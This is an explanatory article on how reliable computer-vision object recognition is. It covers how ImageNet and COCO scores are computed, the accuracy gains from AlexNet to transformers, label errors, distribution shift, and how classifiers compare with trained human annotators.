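# How reliable is computer-vision object recognition? Gains since 2010 and their limits in safety-critical use

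## What does an accuracy figure for object recognition measure?

Object recognition is the part of computer vision that names the things in a picture. Phones use it to sort photographs, and cars use it to look for pedestrians. A classifier assigns a whole image to one of a fixed list of classes, while a detector draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. Researchers have mostly tracked progress by the error rate of classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best error rate in ImageNet's yearly contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to about 2% in 2017. These percentages measure only how often none of a classifier's five guesses matched the recorded label, on photographs from one collection. How much they imply about a camera on a moving vehicle depends on the details of the test.

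### From pixels to scores

A photograph reaches the program as three grids of numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. Most of the fall in error came from classifiers called convolutional neural networks, which the review *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes. The first layer slides a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, across the image. At every position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights, adds them up and replaces any negative total with zero. Each filter thus produces a map of where one simple pattern occurs, typically an edge at a particular angle. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so shifting an edge by a few pixels makes little difference. Later layers repeat the procedure on the maps instead of the pixels, and respond to arrangements of edges,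 then to parts of objects, then to whole objects. The last layer produces one number for each class on the list.

The review gives a network's actual scores for a photograph of a Samoyed (a white, wolf-like dog): 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian, 1.0 for Arctic fox, 0.6 for Eskimo dog, and 0.4 each for white wolf and Siberian husky. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. A further calculation can turn such scores into confidence percentages, but answers given with 90% confidence are not necessarily right nine times in ten.

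The network learns its filters from labelled images rather than having them written by hand. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's scores are from the desired ones and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this with small batches of images until the average error stops falling. This is hard because, as LeCun and colleagues explain, two Samoyeds in different poses can have very different pixels, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds can have almost identical ones. Training has to produce features that ignore the pose but distinguish the animals, and these need not be the features a person would use.

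### Training, validation and test images

A network with millions of adjustable weights can fit its training images very closely, so its score on them is a poor guide to how well it will recognize objects in other images. Developers therefore divide their images into three sets. They use the training images to set the weights and the validation images to choose between versions of the program, such as networks of different sizes. In the scheme taught in Runestone Academy's open textbook, they leave the test images untouched until they have made all their choices, then use them to calculate the final accuracy figure.

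ImageNet's contest followed this scheme. The organisers published the test images but kept the labels, and entrants had to send their answers to a server; ImageNet still asks users to submit no more than twice a week. Practice outside the contest is looser. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes how machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet for anyone to use, although statisticians prescribed locking them away. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) notes that most ImageNet papers both develop and test their models on the validation set. A reported "ImageNet accuracy" is therefore usually the score on 50,000 images whose labels the developers already had. Recht and colleagues checked whether this inflates the results, as one would expect, and found little sign that it does.

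### What is in ImageNet

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, is the main account of the collection. The full ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, which its builders took from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The contest used 1,000 of these categories, chosen so that none contains another. From 2012 on, it had 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per category), 50,000 validation images (50 per category) and 100,000 test images (100 per category). Dog breeds make up 120 of the 1,000 categories, because the organisers swapped in extra breeds in 2012 to test fine distinctions.

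The builders found the photographs by typing the name of each category into several image search engines. For variety, they added related words to the queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare each image with a definition of the category and say whether it contained such an object. Several workers voted on each image, and "Burmese cat" needed more votes than "cat" because people agree on it less readily. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels (0.3%), but later estimates for the validation set put the share of wrong labels above 6%.

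The workers confirmed that the named object was somewhere in the picture, but nobody recorded what else was there. People had chosen to take these pictures and post them online, and a search engine had returned them for the object's name. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the object fills 35.8% of the image in the average class. A distant pedestrian fills far less of the image from a car's camera.

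### Top-1 and top-5 error

Each image has only one recorded label, so a correct answer can count as wrong. The organisers give the example of a photograph that contains a strawberry and an apple but is labelled "strawberry", although "apple" is also correct. The contest therefore accepted five answers per image and counted an error only if none of them matched the recorded label. The top-5 error is the share of test images with such an error. The top-1 error is the share for which the highest-scoring class differs from the recorded label.

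The image in the Samoyed example is labeled "Samoyed", so it counts as correct under both rules. If the label were "Pomeranian", which has the third-highest score, the image would add to the top-1 error but not to the top-5 error. If the label were "white wolf", which has the sixth-highest score, it would add to both.

Reported accuracy depends heavily on the scoring rule. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested in 2019 had a top-1 accuracy of 83% and a top-5 accuracy of 96% on the original validation images, or error rates of 17% and 4%. The famous contest figures are all top-5, so they count some answers as correct that would be wrong for a robot that must act on the model's first choice.

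### Scoring a detector

A classifier labels an image without locating or counting the objects in it, so it can correctly answer "dog" whether the image shows one dog or three. A detector must find every object of every listed class and draw a box around each one, so its accuracy has to be scored differently.

The first step is to decide whether a predicted box is in the right place. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted box and the true box divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. By convention, a box counts as correct if it scores at least 0.5. This threshold is harder to meet for small objects. If a 10-by-10-pixel object sits inside a 20-by-20-pixel predicted box, the score is only 100/400, or 0.25, even though the box is off by about 5 pixels in each dimension, roughly the same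 error as a human annotator's. ImageNet's contest therefore lowered the threshold for objects smaller than about 25 by 25 pixels.

Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct. Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector finds. The review *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) points out that failing to detect an object that is not there does not count in the measure. A detector therefore gets no score for correctly reporting nothing, so it has no "accuracy" in the sense used for classifiers.

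Suppose some street photographs contain four pedestrians, A to D, and a detector returns six boxes, each with a confidence score. The scorer goes through the boxes from the highest confidence score to the lowest.

| Confidence | What the box covers | Counts as | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Pedestrian A | Correct | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 0.90 | Pedestrian B | Correct | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
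| 0.80 | Pedestrian A again | False | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 0.60 | Pedestrian C | Correct | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 0.40 | A lamp post | False | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 0.30 | Pedestrian D, overlap only 0.3 | False | 3/6 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% |

The duplicate box on A and the badly placed box on D both count as false reports. D also counts as missed, even though the detector reacted to something there. Whoever installs the detector must choose a confidence cut-off below which it ignores boxes. At a cut-off of 0.85, it makes no false reports but misses half the pedestrians. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 lets it find three of the four, with one false report.

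To compare detectors without choosing a cut-off, researchers plot precision against recall for all possible cut-offs and take the area under the curve, called the average precision. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) sets out the procedure step by step. In the example, each pedestrian found adds a quarter to recall, at the precision of that row, and pedestrian D adds nothing, so the average precision is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of this number over all classes. If the same detector reached 0.91 on cars, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.80. On COCO, another widely used set of photographs for detection, the headline figure also averages over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

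An engineer cannot use average precision to predict how often a detector will miss objects. An average precision of 0.69 does not mean that the detector finds 69% of pedestrians. A vehicle runs one configuration of a detector, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that such systems are safe, says that these averages, which exist to compare algorithms, give relatively little information about the absolute performance of one particular configuration.

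### What the score is an estimate of

For a classifier the arithmetic is simpler. Recht and colleagues write the test error as an average over the test set:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq y]$$

Here *S* is the test set and |*S*| the number of images in it, *x* is an image, *y* its recorded label, and *f*(*x*) the classifier's answer. The term in the sum is 1 when answer and label differ and 0 when they agree. (For top-5 error it is 1 only when all five answers differ from the label.)

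Nobody cares about those particular images for their own sake. The quantity of interest is the error on images that the classifier has yet to meet:

$$L_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq y]$$

*D* stands for the distribution of images, the process that makes some pictures common and others rare, and the expression is the probability of an error on a new image from that process. The test error is a good estimate of this probability when the test images are a random sample from *D* and the developers did not tune the classifier to them. Under those conditions, Recht and colleagues put the uncertainty for 10,000 images at no more than one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence. For the winner of the 2014 contest, which had an error of 6.66% on 100,000 images, Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a 99.9% confidence interval of 6.40% to 6.92%.

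These narrow intervals account only for the randomness of sampling test images from *D*. Applying the score to a new use requires assuming that future images will come from the same distribution as the test images, an assumption that Recht and colleagues judge to underlie essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning. It may be roughly true for a library of web photos, but for a delivery robot it depends on pavements, weather and lenses, and further testing on ImageNet can't show whether it holds. Hardt lists poor transfer from benchmarks to the real world among critics' standing objections.

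This assumption fails under distribution shift, a difference between the images a system was trained and tested on and those it receives in use. A new camera, snow, another country's road signs or the passage of time can cause it. Recht and colleagues note that cars and mobile phones have changed in appearance since ImageNet was created in the late 2000s. A shift can lower accuracy without being obvious to a person. When the researchers collected a new test set by following ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could, the best model's top-1 accuracy dropped from 83% to 72%.

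The long tail, meaning the many kinds of object or situation that are each rare but together common, is a separate problem that remains even if the distribution never changes. If a thousand unusual things each appear in one street image out of 100,000, together they turn up in about one image in a hundred. Yet a random test set of 50,000 images would contain, on average, half an example of each, which is too few to tell which of them the system gets wrong. ImageNet's classification test avoids this problem by using the same number of images for every class, so its average does not reflect how often things occur in the world. The class sizes in its detection set are more realistic, ranging from 31 to 12,824 labelled objects per class in the validation images, with a median of 111.

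### When a setting is safety-critical

The stated purpose of the ImageNet contest was to estimate what photographs contain, for retrieval and automatic annotation. In retrieval, a mistake puts a wrong picture in the search results, the user skips it, and one mistake is about as bad as another. Recognition becomes safety-critical when some errors do far more harm than others and no person checks each output before something acts on it.

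Test error gives every mistake the same weight. The contest at first also tried a "hierarchical" error, which used distance in a tree of word meanings to penalize confusing a dog with a container ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues found that it ranked the entries in the same order as top-1 and top-5 error, and they dropped it after 2011. That was reasonable for picking a winner, but the ranking of entries is irrelevant to safety, and distance in the tree is a poor measure of danger. A car that mistakes a plastic bag for a rock brakes unnecessarily, while mistaking a rock for a plastic bag may wreck it, yet the two confusions are equally far apart in the tree.

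The lack of a human check matters because of the number of images classified. A classifier that handles ten frames a second with a 1% error rate gives a wrong answer every ten seconds on average. Successive frames resemble each other, so in practice the errors would cluster, with long correct stretches between them. If a misclassified object stays in view, classifying it again a tenth of a second later will often produce the same wrong answer.

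## How much did accuracy rise after 2010, and why?

The table gives each year's best top-5 error in the ImageNet contest among entries trained only on the images the organisers supplied. *ILSVRC2017 overview* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) charts the whole series in rounded figures. The decimals for 2011 and 2013 come from Russakovsky and colleagues.

| Year | Best entry | Top-5 error | Change from the year before |
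|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | −9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | −36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | −29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | −43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | −46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | −16% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | −25% |

Many accounts give AlexNet's 2012 error as 15.3%. ImageNet (2012) lists that figure for a version that also trained on images from the wider ImageNet collection, and 16.4% for the version that did not. In 2013 extra data lowered the best error from 11.7% to 11.2%, but by the last contests it made little or no difference. Trimps-Soushen had an error of 2.99% in 2016 both with and without extra annotations. In 2017 the best entry with extra images had an error of 2.71%, well behind the winner, and ImageNet's results show that the same team got 2.74% without them.

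Between 2010 and 2017, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 97.75%, an increase of only about a third. The error rate fell by 26 percentage points, or by a factor of 12.5, halving about every two years. In *Where have we been?*, their closing talk, the founders Li and Deng call this a tenfold reduction. The ratio of errors is the most useful of these measures for anyone who has to deal with the mistakes. Out of 1,000 photographs, the 2010 program failed on 282 and the 2017 program on about 23.

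Most of the later winners were ensembles, which run several networks on each image and combine their scores. The best single ResNet had an error of 4.49% on the validation images, compared with 3.57% for the ensemble on the test images. A robot with limited computing power may be able to run only one network.

### Hand-designed features

Before AlexNet, the leading programs learned mainly the last step of recognition from labelled images, and engineers designed the earlier steps by hand. The University of Oxford's 2012 entry was typical. It cut small patches from across the image at several scales and described each one with a fixed method called SIFT, which records how strongly the brightness changes in each of several directions. It described the colours in a similar way.

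The program then compared these descriptions with 1,024 typical patterns it had found by grouping patches. For each pattern, it recorded how the image's patches differed from it on average. The result, a Fisher vector, was a list of about 135,000 numbers for each type of description. Finally, a linear classifier scored each class with a weighted sum of these numbers. Training on the labels set only the weights, so it could not recover a detail that SIFT had discarded, even if that detail distinguished two breeds of dog.

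By 2012 this approach was producing very little further improvement. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, combined four kinds of hand-designed description in four ways and got error rates between 26.2% and 27.0%. Oxford's best result was also 27.0%, and a joint team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA got 27.1%.

### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto instead trained every step from the raw pixels to the class scores. Their network had 60 million weights, in five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. Convolutional networks such as LeNet (1998) already existed, but ImageNet now offered over a million labelled photographs, and the team had found ways to train a large network on them.

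Slow training was one obstacle. A filter repeats the same multiplications at every position in an image, and a graphics processor, a chip developed for video games, can do many of them at once. Training AlexNet took about a week on two of these chips.

The choice of unit also made training faster. Earlier networks usually passed each total through an S-shaped curve that is almost flat for large totals. Changing a weight there barely changes the output, which gives the training algorithm little information about which way to adjust it. AlexNet's units replaced negative totals with zero and left positive totals unchanged, so the slope is 1 for every positive total, however large.

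The network had 60 million weights and 1.28 million training images, or nearly 50 weights per image, so it could easily have memorised the images. Methods that discourage memorisation are called regularisation. The Toronto team used dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Because no unit can then depend on any particular other unit, training favours features that are useful in many combinations.

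### Was AlexNet a break with the trend?

*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that AlexNet arrived about three years ahead of the earlier trend. The winning error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points in one year, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate.

How far ahead AlexNet was depends on what counts as steady progress. Going from 50% to 49% error is presumably easier than halving an error of 2%, so AI Impacts prefers scales that give more weight to improvements at low error rates. AlexNet was four years ahead on a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage cuts count equally, and six years ahead on a scale of one divided by the error rate. Both estimates, like the one on a linear scale, fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts uses as its mark for a large discontinuity.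 All three use the 16.4% result; using 15.3% instead gives roughly three, five and seven years on the linear, logarithmic and reciprocal scales.

None of these numbers is very reliable, because two points are a poor basis for estimating a trend, and AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve ambiguous. The organisers also changed the list of classes in 2012, when they added the extra dog breeds. Comparing the winner with that year's runner-up is more reliable, because both were tested on the same images and the comparison requires no assumption about trends. The runner-up had an error of 26.2%, almost ten points higher than the winner's.

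### Greater depth and residual connections

The next improvements came from stacking more layers. AlexNet had eight layers with weights, while the leading networks of 2014, GoogLeNet and VGG, had about twenty. Three stacked layers of 3-by-3 filters respond to the same 7-by-7 area as a single 7-by-7 filter, but use 27 weights per input map instead of 49. They also set negative values to zero three times instead of once, so they can represent more complicated patterns.

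Deeper networks did not necessarily need more weights. *MAPS* (2026), which compares 20 vision models on synthetic scenes, lists AlexNet with 61.1 million weights and a top-1 accuracy of 56.5%, and the deeper GoogLeNet with 6.6 million weights and 69.8%. Both accuracy figures are for single networks trained only on ImageNet.

Beyond a certain depth, however, extra layers made networks less accurate. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on a smaller collection of images. The deeper network had the higher error even on its training images, so overfitting was not the cause. It had enough capacity to match the 20-layer network, since its other 36 layers could have passed on their input unchanged, but the training algorithm failed to find such a solution.

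The remedy was to let each block of layers compute a correction to its input. If *x* is the input and *F*(*x*) the correction, the output of the block is

$$y = x + F(x)$$

The network can learn to pass the input on unchanged just by pushing the weights inside *F* towards zero. This is much easier than training a stack of filters to reproduce its input exactly.

The addition probably also helps the early layers learn. To calculate how an early weight affects the error, the training algorithm multiplies the layers' slopes, from the output back to that weight. If 50 layers each had a slope of 0.9, the product would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and the early layers would barely change. The slope of a residual block is 1 + *F*′(*x*), which stays close to 1 when the correction is small.

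He and colleagues used these connections to train networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as deep as VGG. An ensemble of their networks won the 2015 contest with an error below the 5.1% that the organisers had measured for a trained person. The 2017 winner, SENet, added a small side network that strengthens or weakens each filter's map depending on the whole image.

Better training explains some of the accuracy gains credited to new network designs. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) collected refinements that other papers had mentioned only briefly or included only in their source code, mostly changes to the training procedure. Together they raised the top-1 accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet from 75.3% to 79.29%. Comparing an old network with a new one can therefore overstate the value of the new design if the old one was not trained with the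 newer methods.

### Transformers and larger collections

In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which has no sliding filters in its main layers. It cuts the image into square patches, for example 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers that also encodes its position. Each layer then mixes information between patches by a calculation called attention. From each patch *i* the network computes a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, all lists of numbers, using learned weights. The new description of the patch is a weighted average of all the values:

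$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query. The weight *a*ᵢⱼ is large when the query of patch *i* matches the key of patch *j*, wherever the two patches are. A patch showing a dog's head can affect the description of a patch showing its tail in one layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect distant parts of an image.

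A convolutional network has useful assumptions built in, namely that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an edge is an edge wherever it appears. A transformer has the drawback of having to learn such regularities from examples, so it benefits more from a very large training set. Developers usually pretrain the network on a collection bigger than ImageNet, then continue training on ImageNet's own images so that it learns the 1,000 classes. By 2017, Google's internal JFT collection had more than 300 million images in 18,291 categories. Software had assigned the labels, and roughly a fifth were wrong.

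Li and Deng quote a finding by Sun and colleagues (2017) that performance on vision tasks kept rising by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training images. This fits the contest results, where modest additions to an already large training set barely improved performance.

Pretraining also improves the accuracy of convolutional networks. *MAPS* reports 84.1% top-1 accuracy for ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, trained on only the usual 1,000 classes. Codesota's *ImageNet (ILSVRC)*, an online leaderboard, lists 86.3% for a version pretrained on ImageNet's full set of nearly 22,000 categories. Different teams trained the two versions, so different settings may explain some of the 2.2-point gap. Still, a convolutional network can get within a few points of the best transformers, which suggests that the amount of data matters at least as much as the switch to attention.

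### Why top-1 accuracy has stalled near 91%

After the contest ended, researchers mostly reported top-1 accuracy on the validation images. CoCa, a Google model trained on images paired with text, reached 91% in May 2022 and was still first on Codesota's leaderboard in May 2026. The next three models, all from 2023, were SoViT-400M (90.3%), EVA-02 (90.0%) and ViT-22B (89.5%). The most recent model in the top ten, InternViT-6B from June 2024, had 88.2%. The leaderboard lists only ten top-1 results and could easily omit a slightly higher one, but it shows no substantial advance in four years.

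The labels are one likely reason. If more than 6% of the validation labels are wrong, as later estimates suggest, a model that named every object correctly would score less than 94%. CoCa is only about three points below that. A model can score higher by repeating the labellers' mistakes, but that would not make it better at recognising objects. It may have learned to do so from similar mistakes in the training labels. A model also loses points when a photograph contains several listed objects and it names one that isn't the label.

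Researchers also have less reason to pursue higher scores. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the contest's classification track as retired, with its purpose essentially achieved. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, describes the field's move from recognition to reasoning. CoCa correctly classifies 350 more of the 50,000 images than the second-place model, a difference few users would notice.

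A small robot may fall far short of this record. *CoDAT* (2026) compares compact classifiers on two small computers, the Jetson AGX Orin, which is common in robotics, and the much cheaper Raspberry Pi 5. The models it timed have top-1 accuracies of 70.5% to 75.7%. The most accurate, EfficientFormerv2-S0, still makes almost three times as many errors as CoCa. It took 0.8 milliseconds per image on the Jetson and 18.6 on the Raspberry Pi. The Jetson therefore has time to run a larger network, but the Raspberry Pi has much less time to spare if it must keep up with a camera and do other work.

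### Progress in detection

A robot usually needs a detector because it has to know where things are. In ImageNet's detection contest, which covered 200 classes, the best mean average precision rose from 23% in 2013 to 44% in 2014, 62% in 2015, 66% in 2016 and 73% in 2017. Li and Deng describe this as a threefold improvement.

Much of the gain came from better classifiers. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that may contain an object, then runs a classification network on each region, so a better network improves the whole detector. The Microsoft team that won the 2015 classification contest with ResNet also won the detection contest, with the best entry in 194 of the 200 classes, according to ImageNet's results.

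Faster networks were less accurate. One 2017 entrant, Handsight, reported that its network could process 39 images a second on a single graphics card, but an entry that combined three versions of it scored 32.7%, less than half the winner's 73.2%. Combining networks raised accuracy, as it did in classification. The 2016 winners scored 66.3% with six networks and 63.4% with their best single one, according to ImageNet.

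The organisers also tested detection in video, which is closer to what a robot's camera records. Across 30 classes of object, the best score rose from 68% in 2015 to 82% in 2017. When entrants also had to follow each object from frame to frame and were scored under a stricter rule, the best 2017 result was 64%.

Since then the main test has been COCO, which *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) describes as 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects in 80 categories. The average image contains 7.7 objects. In 2015, He and colleagues replaced the VGG network inside an existing detector with a residual network, which raised its average precision on COCO from 21.2% to 27.2%. Their full ensemble won that year's COCO contest with about 37%. The 2017 winner reached 52.5%, and a transformer-based detector called Co-DETR reached 66% in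 2023. Researchers still use COCO. *Match One, Learn with Graph* (2026), which proposes a new way to train transformer-based detectors, reports its main results on it.

A COCO score of 66% is not directly comparable to a classification accuracy of 91%, because a detector also loses points for missed objects, false reports and badly placed boxes. In the 2017 contest, for example, one team's entry had a top-5 classification error of 3.4%, which rose to 6.2% when the answer also had to include a box in the right place.

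COCO's averaging over ten overlap thresholds lowers the score further. If a detector finds and correctly names every object with no false detections, but all its boxes overlap the true ones by 0.72, it scores 100% at the single threshold of 0.5. Its COCO average is only 50%, because its boxes count as correct at the five thresholds from 0.50 to 0.70 and wrong at the five from 0.75 to 0.95. The 2015 COCO winner scored 59% at the 0.5 threshold and 37% on the averaged measure. Boxes that overlap by 0.72 may be adequate for a vehicle deciding whether to brake for a pedestrian but too loose for a robot arm about to grasp a cup. A single COCO score does not separate points lost to loose boxes from points lost to missed objects. *Match One, Learn with Graph* therefore also reports scores at separate thresholds and object sizes, and measures how many objects the detector finds when limited to 10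 or 100 boxes per image.

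## Are classifiers now better than people at ImageNet?

The claim that classifiers outperform people at ImageNet rests on a comparison with one person, whose top-5 error was 5.1%. ResNet's winning entry of 2015 had an error of 3.57%, and every later winner did better. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trace the first claims of superhuman accuracy to a paper from early 2015 with "Surpassing human-level performance" in its title.

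### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

The organisers of the contest, Russakovsky and colleagues, measured that score with a web page that showed a test photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. The annotator chose five categories per photograph, as many guesses as the programs had. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they did not know which categories existed, so the organisers relied on two annotators who practised first.

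In the original comparison, one annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute and got 76 (5.1%) wrong. GoogLeNet, the best program of 2014, got 102 (6.8%) of the same images wrong. The other annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8%. Almost half of this annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list.

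People do worse without practice. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports an informal test in which five people had error rates from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. AlexNet beat that median in 2012. The better annotator's 76 errors in 1,500 images give a 95% interval of roughly 4.0% to 6.2%, which accounts for sampling error but not for differences between people. ResNet's best single network, with an error rate of 4.49%, falls inside that interval.

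The organisers also sorted the errors by cause. The table leaves out the rarer causes.

| Cause of the error | Annotator (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Did not think of the category | 18 | – |
| Several listed objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changed colours or contrast | 0 | 13 |
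| Painting, toy, statue or similar | 0 | 6 |

The annotator made 46 of 76 errors by confusing breeds or species or by forgetting a category. Without those errors, the error rate would have been 2%. The comparison therefore largely tested knowledge of natural history and memory for the list of categories. GoogLeNet had trained on at least 732 images of each category, while the annotator had 13 to look at. GoogLeNet's weaknesses are more worrying for use in a vehicle. It failed on 22 images because the object was small or thin, which caused none of the annotator's errors.

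### Five trained people

Shankar and colleagues compared people and classifiers more fairly by allowing one answer per image and counting it as correct if it matched any valid label, a measure they call multi-label accuracy. To find out which labels were valid, three of them spent three months reviewing 182,597 different predictions that 72 models had made on about 40,000 images.

Five of the researchers then trained for the test. They practised telling apart similar categories, such as the different terriers or the different monkeys, got help from a dog-show judge and wrote a 400-page guide to the categories. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 training images per category. Each labelled 2,000 photographs, half from ImageNet's validation set and half from the new set that Recht and colleagues collected, at a median of 26 seconds per image.

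On the original images, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%. The best model, pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored 95.5%, below three of the five. The best person's lead over the model was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037), and choosing the best of five people after the test exaggerates even that. It is fair to call people and the best model about level in 2020. On the new images, every person stayed within one point of their original score, while the model fell to 89.6%.

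Results differed greatly between animals and objects. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, all five people were more accurate than the best model, scoring 97.0% to 99.1% against its 95.0%. The ten images that all five people misclassified showed nine dogs and a monkey. Of the 27 images that all 72 models misclassified, 19 showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

The participants were not typical, because they had designed the study and three of them had already seen the test images while reviewing labels. Those three did not look at the data for six months before training. The two who had never seen the images scored 95.7% and 97.3%, so memory is unlikely to explain the result. The study measured how well people do after serious preparation and with reference material at hand, which is roughly what training gives a network.

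### Faults in the answer key

Shankar and colleagues needed new labels because the original ones are a poor standard for judging programs that are right about nine times in ten. Many of the labelling errors arose because ImageNet's workers judged only one proposed name per photograph, and a name can look plausible until one sees the alternatives. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car".

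Photographs with several objects cause more trouble. Shankar and colleagues found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the validation images, with an average of 2.3 labels each. One wedding scene has the groom, the gown and the bow tie in the foreground, but its recorded label is "picket fence", for the fence behind them. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop in accuracy on the newly collected images to their higher share of such pictures.

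Some categories also overlap, although the organisers had chosen them so that none contained another in WordNet. "Tusker" means any animal with visible tusks, which includes most African elephants. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate categories because WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for lighting fires, but the photographs in both show sunglasses. A program that recognises the sunglasses in a picture therefore still cannot tell which of the two labels will be marked correct.

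Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set. They collected suggested labels from a varied group of models and, wherever the models did not all agree with the original label, asked five people which of the suggested objects were present. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images had no acceptable label.

They then compared gains in accuracy on the two sets of labels. Each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 of a point on the new ones among the less accurate half of their models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Much of the later improvement on the original labels therefore did not appear when people judged the answers afresh.

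Most ImageNet photographs in the category "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that recognised all these objects and named one valid object at random would match the recorded label about 30% of the time, yet two leading models matched it 71% of the time. They had apparently learned which label such a photograph was likely to have in ImageNet. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, because a search for "desktop computer" probably returns pictures in which the computer is more prominent than the desk. But Beyer and colleagues found the same pattern across 253 ambiguous categories, where the best models matched the recorded label more often than random choice among the valid labels would.

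### The mistakes that remained in 2022

If the labels are this unreliable, a very accurate model's apparent errors may be correct answers. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked this for a large vision transformer with a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. The model made 676 apparent mistakes on the images that Shankar and colleagues had relabelled, and a panel of five researchers reviewed every one.

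About 44% of the model's apparent mistakes turned out to be acceptable, unclear or the fault of the label. In the case that gave the paper its title, the label was "dough" and the model had predicted "bagel" for an unbaked bagel. In another, the model had classified an ordinary-looking yellow car as a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same car model and number plate design, confirming a prediction that a hurried reviewer would have marked wrong.

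That left 378 real mistakes. The panel classed about 41% of them as major, meaning that anyone who knew the categories would find the answer obviously wrong, as when the model called a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Confusing two breeds of large white dog was a minor mistake. Most of the 378 were confusions between similar things, but in about 14% the model had apparently relied on the surroundings or named something quite unlike the object. In one case, it answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no computer.

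After these corrections, the model was 97.9% accurate and made major mistakes on just under 1% of the photographs. A second model, Greedy Soups, was 98.6% accurate and made major mistakes on about 0.5%. Vasudevan and colleagues then compared both models with the best of the five people from 2020, using the same 1,000 original images and the corrected labels.

| | All categories | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
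|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Vision transformer | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Greedy Soups beat the person by 1.2 points, or 12 images in 1,000. Its whole lead came from images of organisms. On the roughly 590 images of objects, the two were effectively tied, with the person ahead by about one image.

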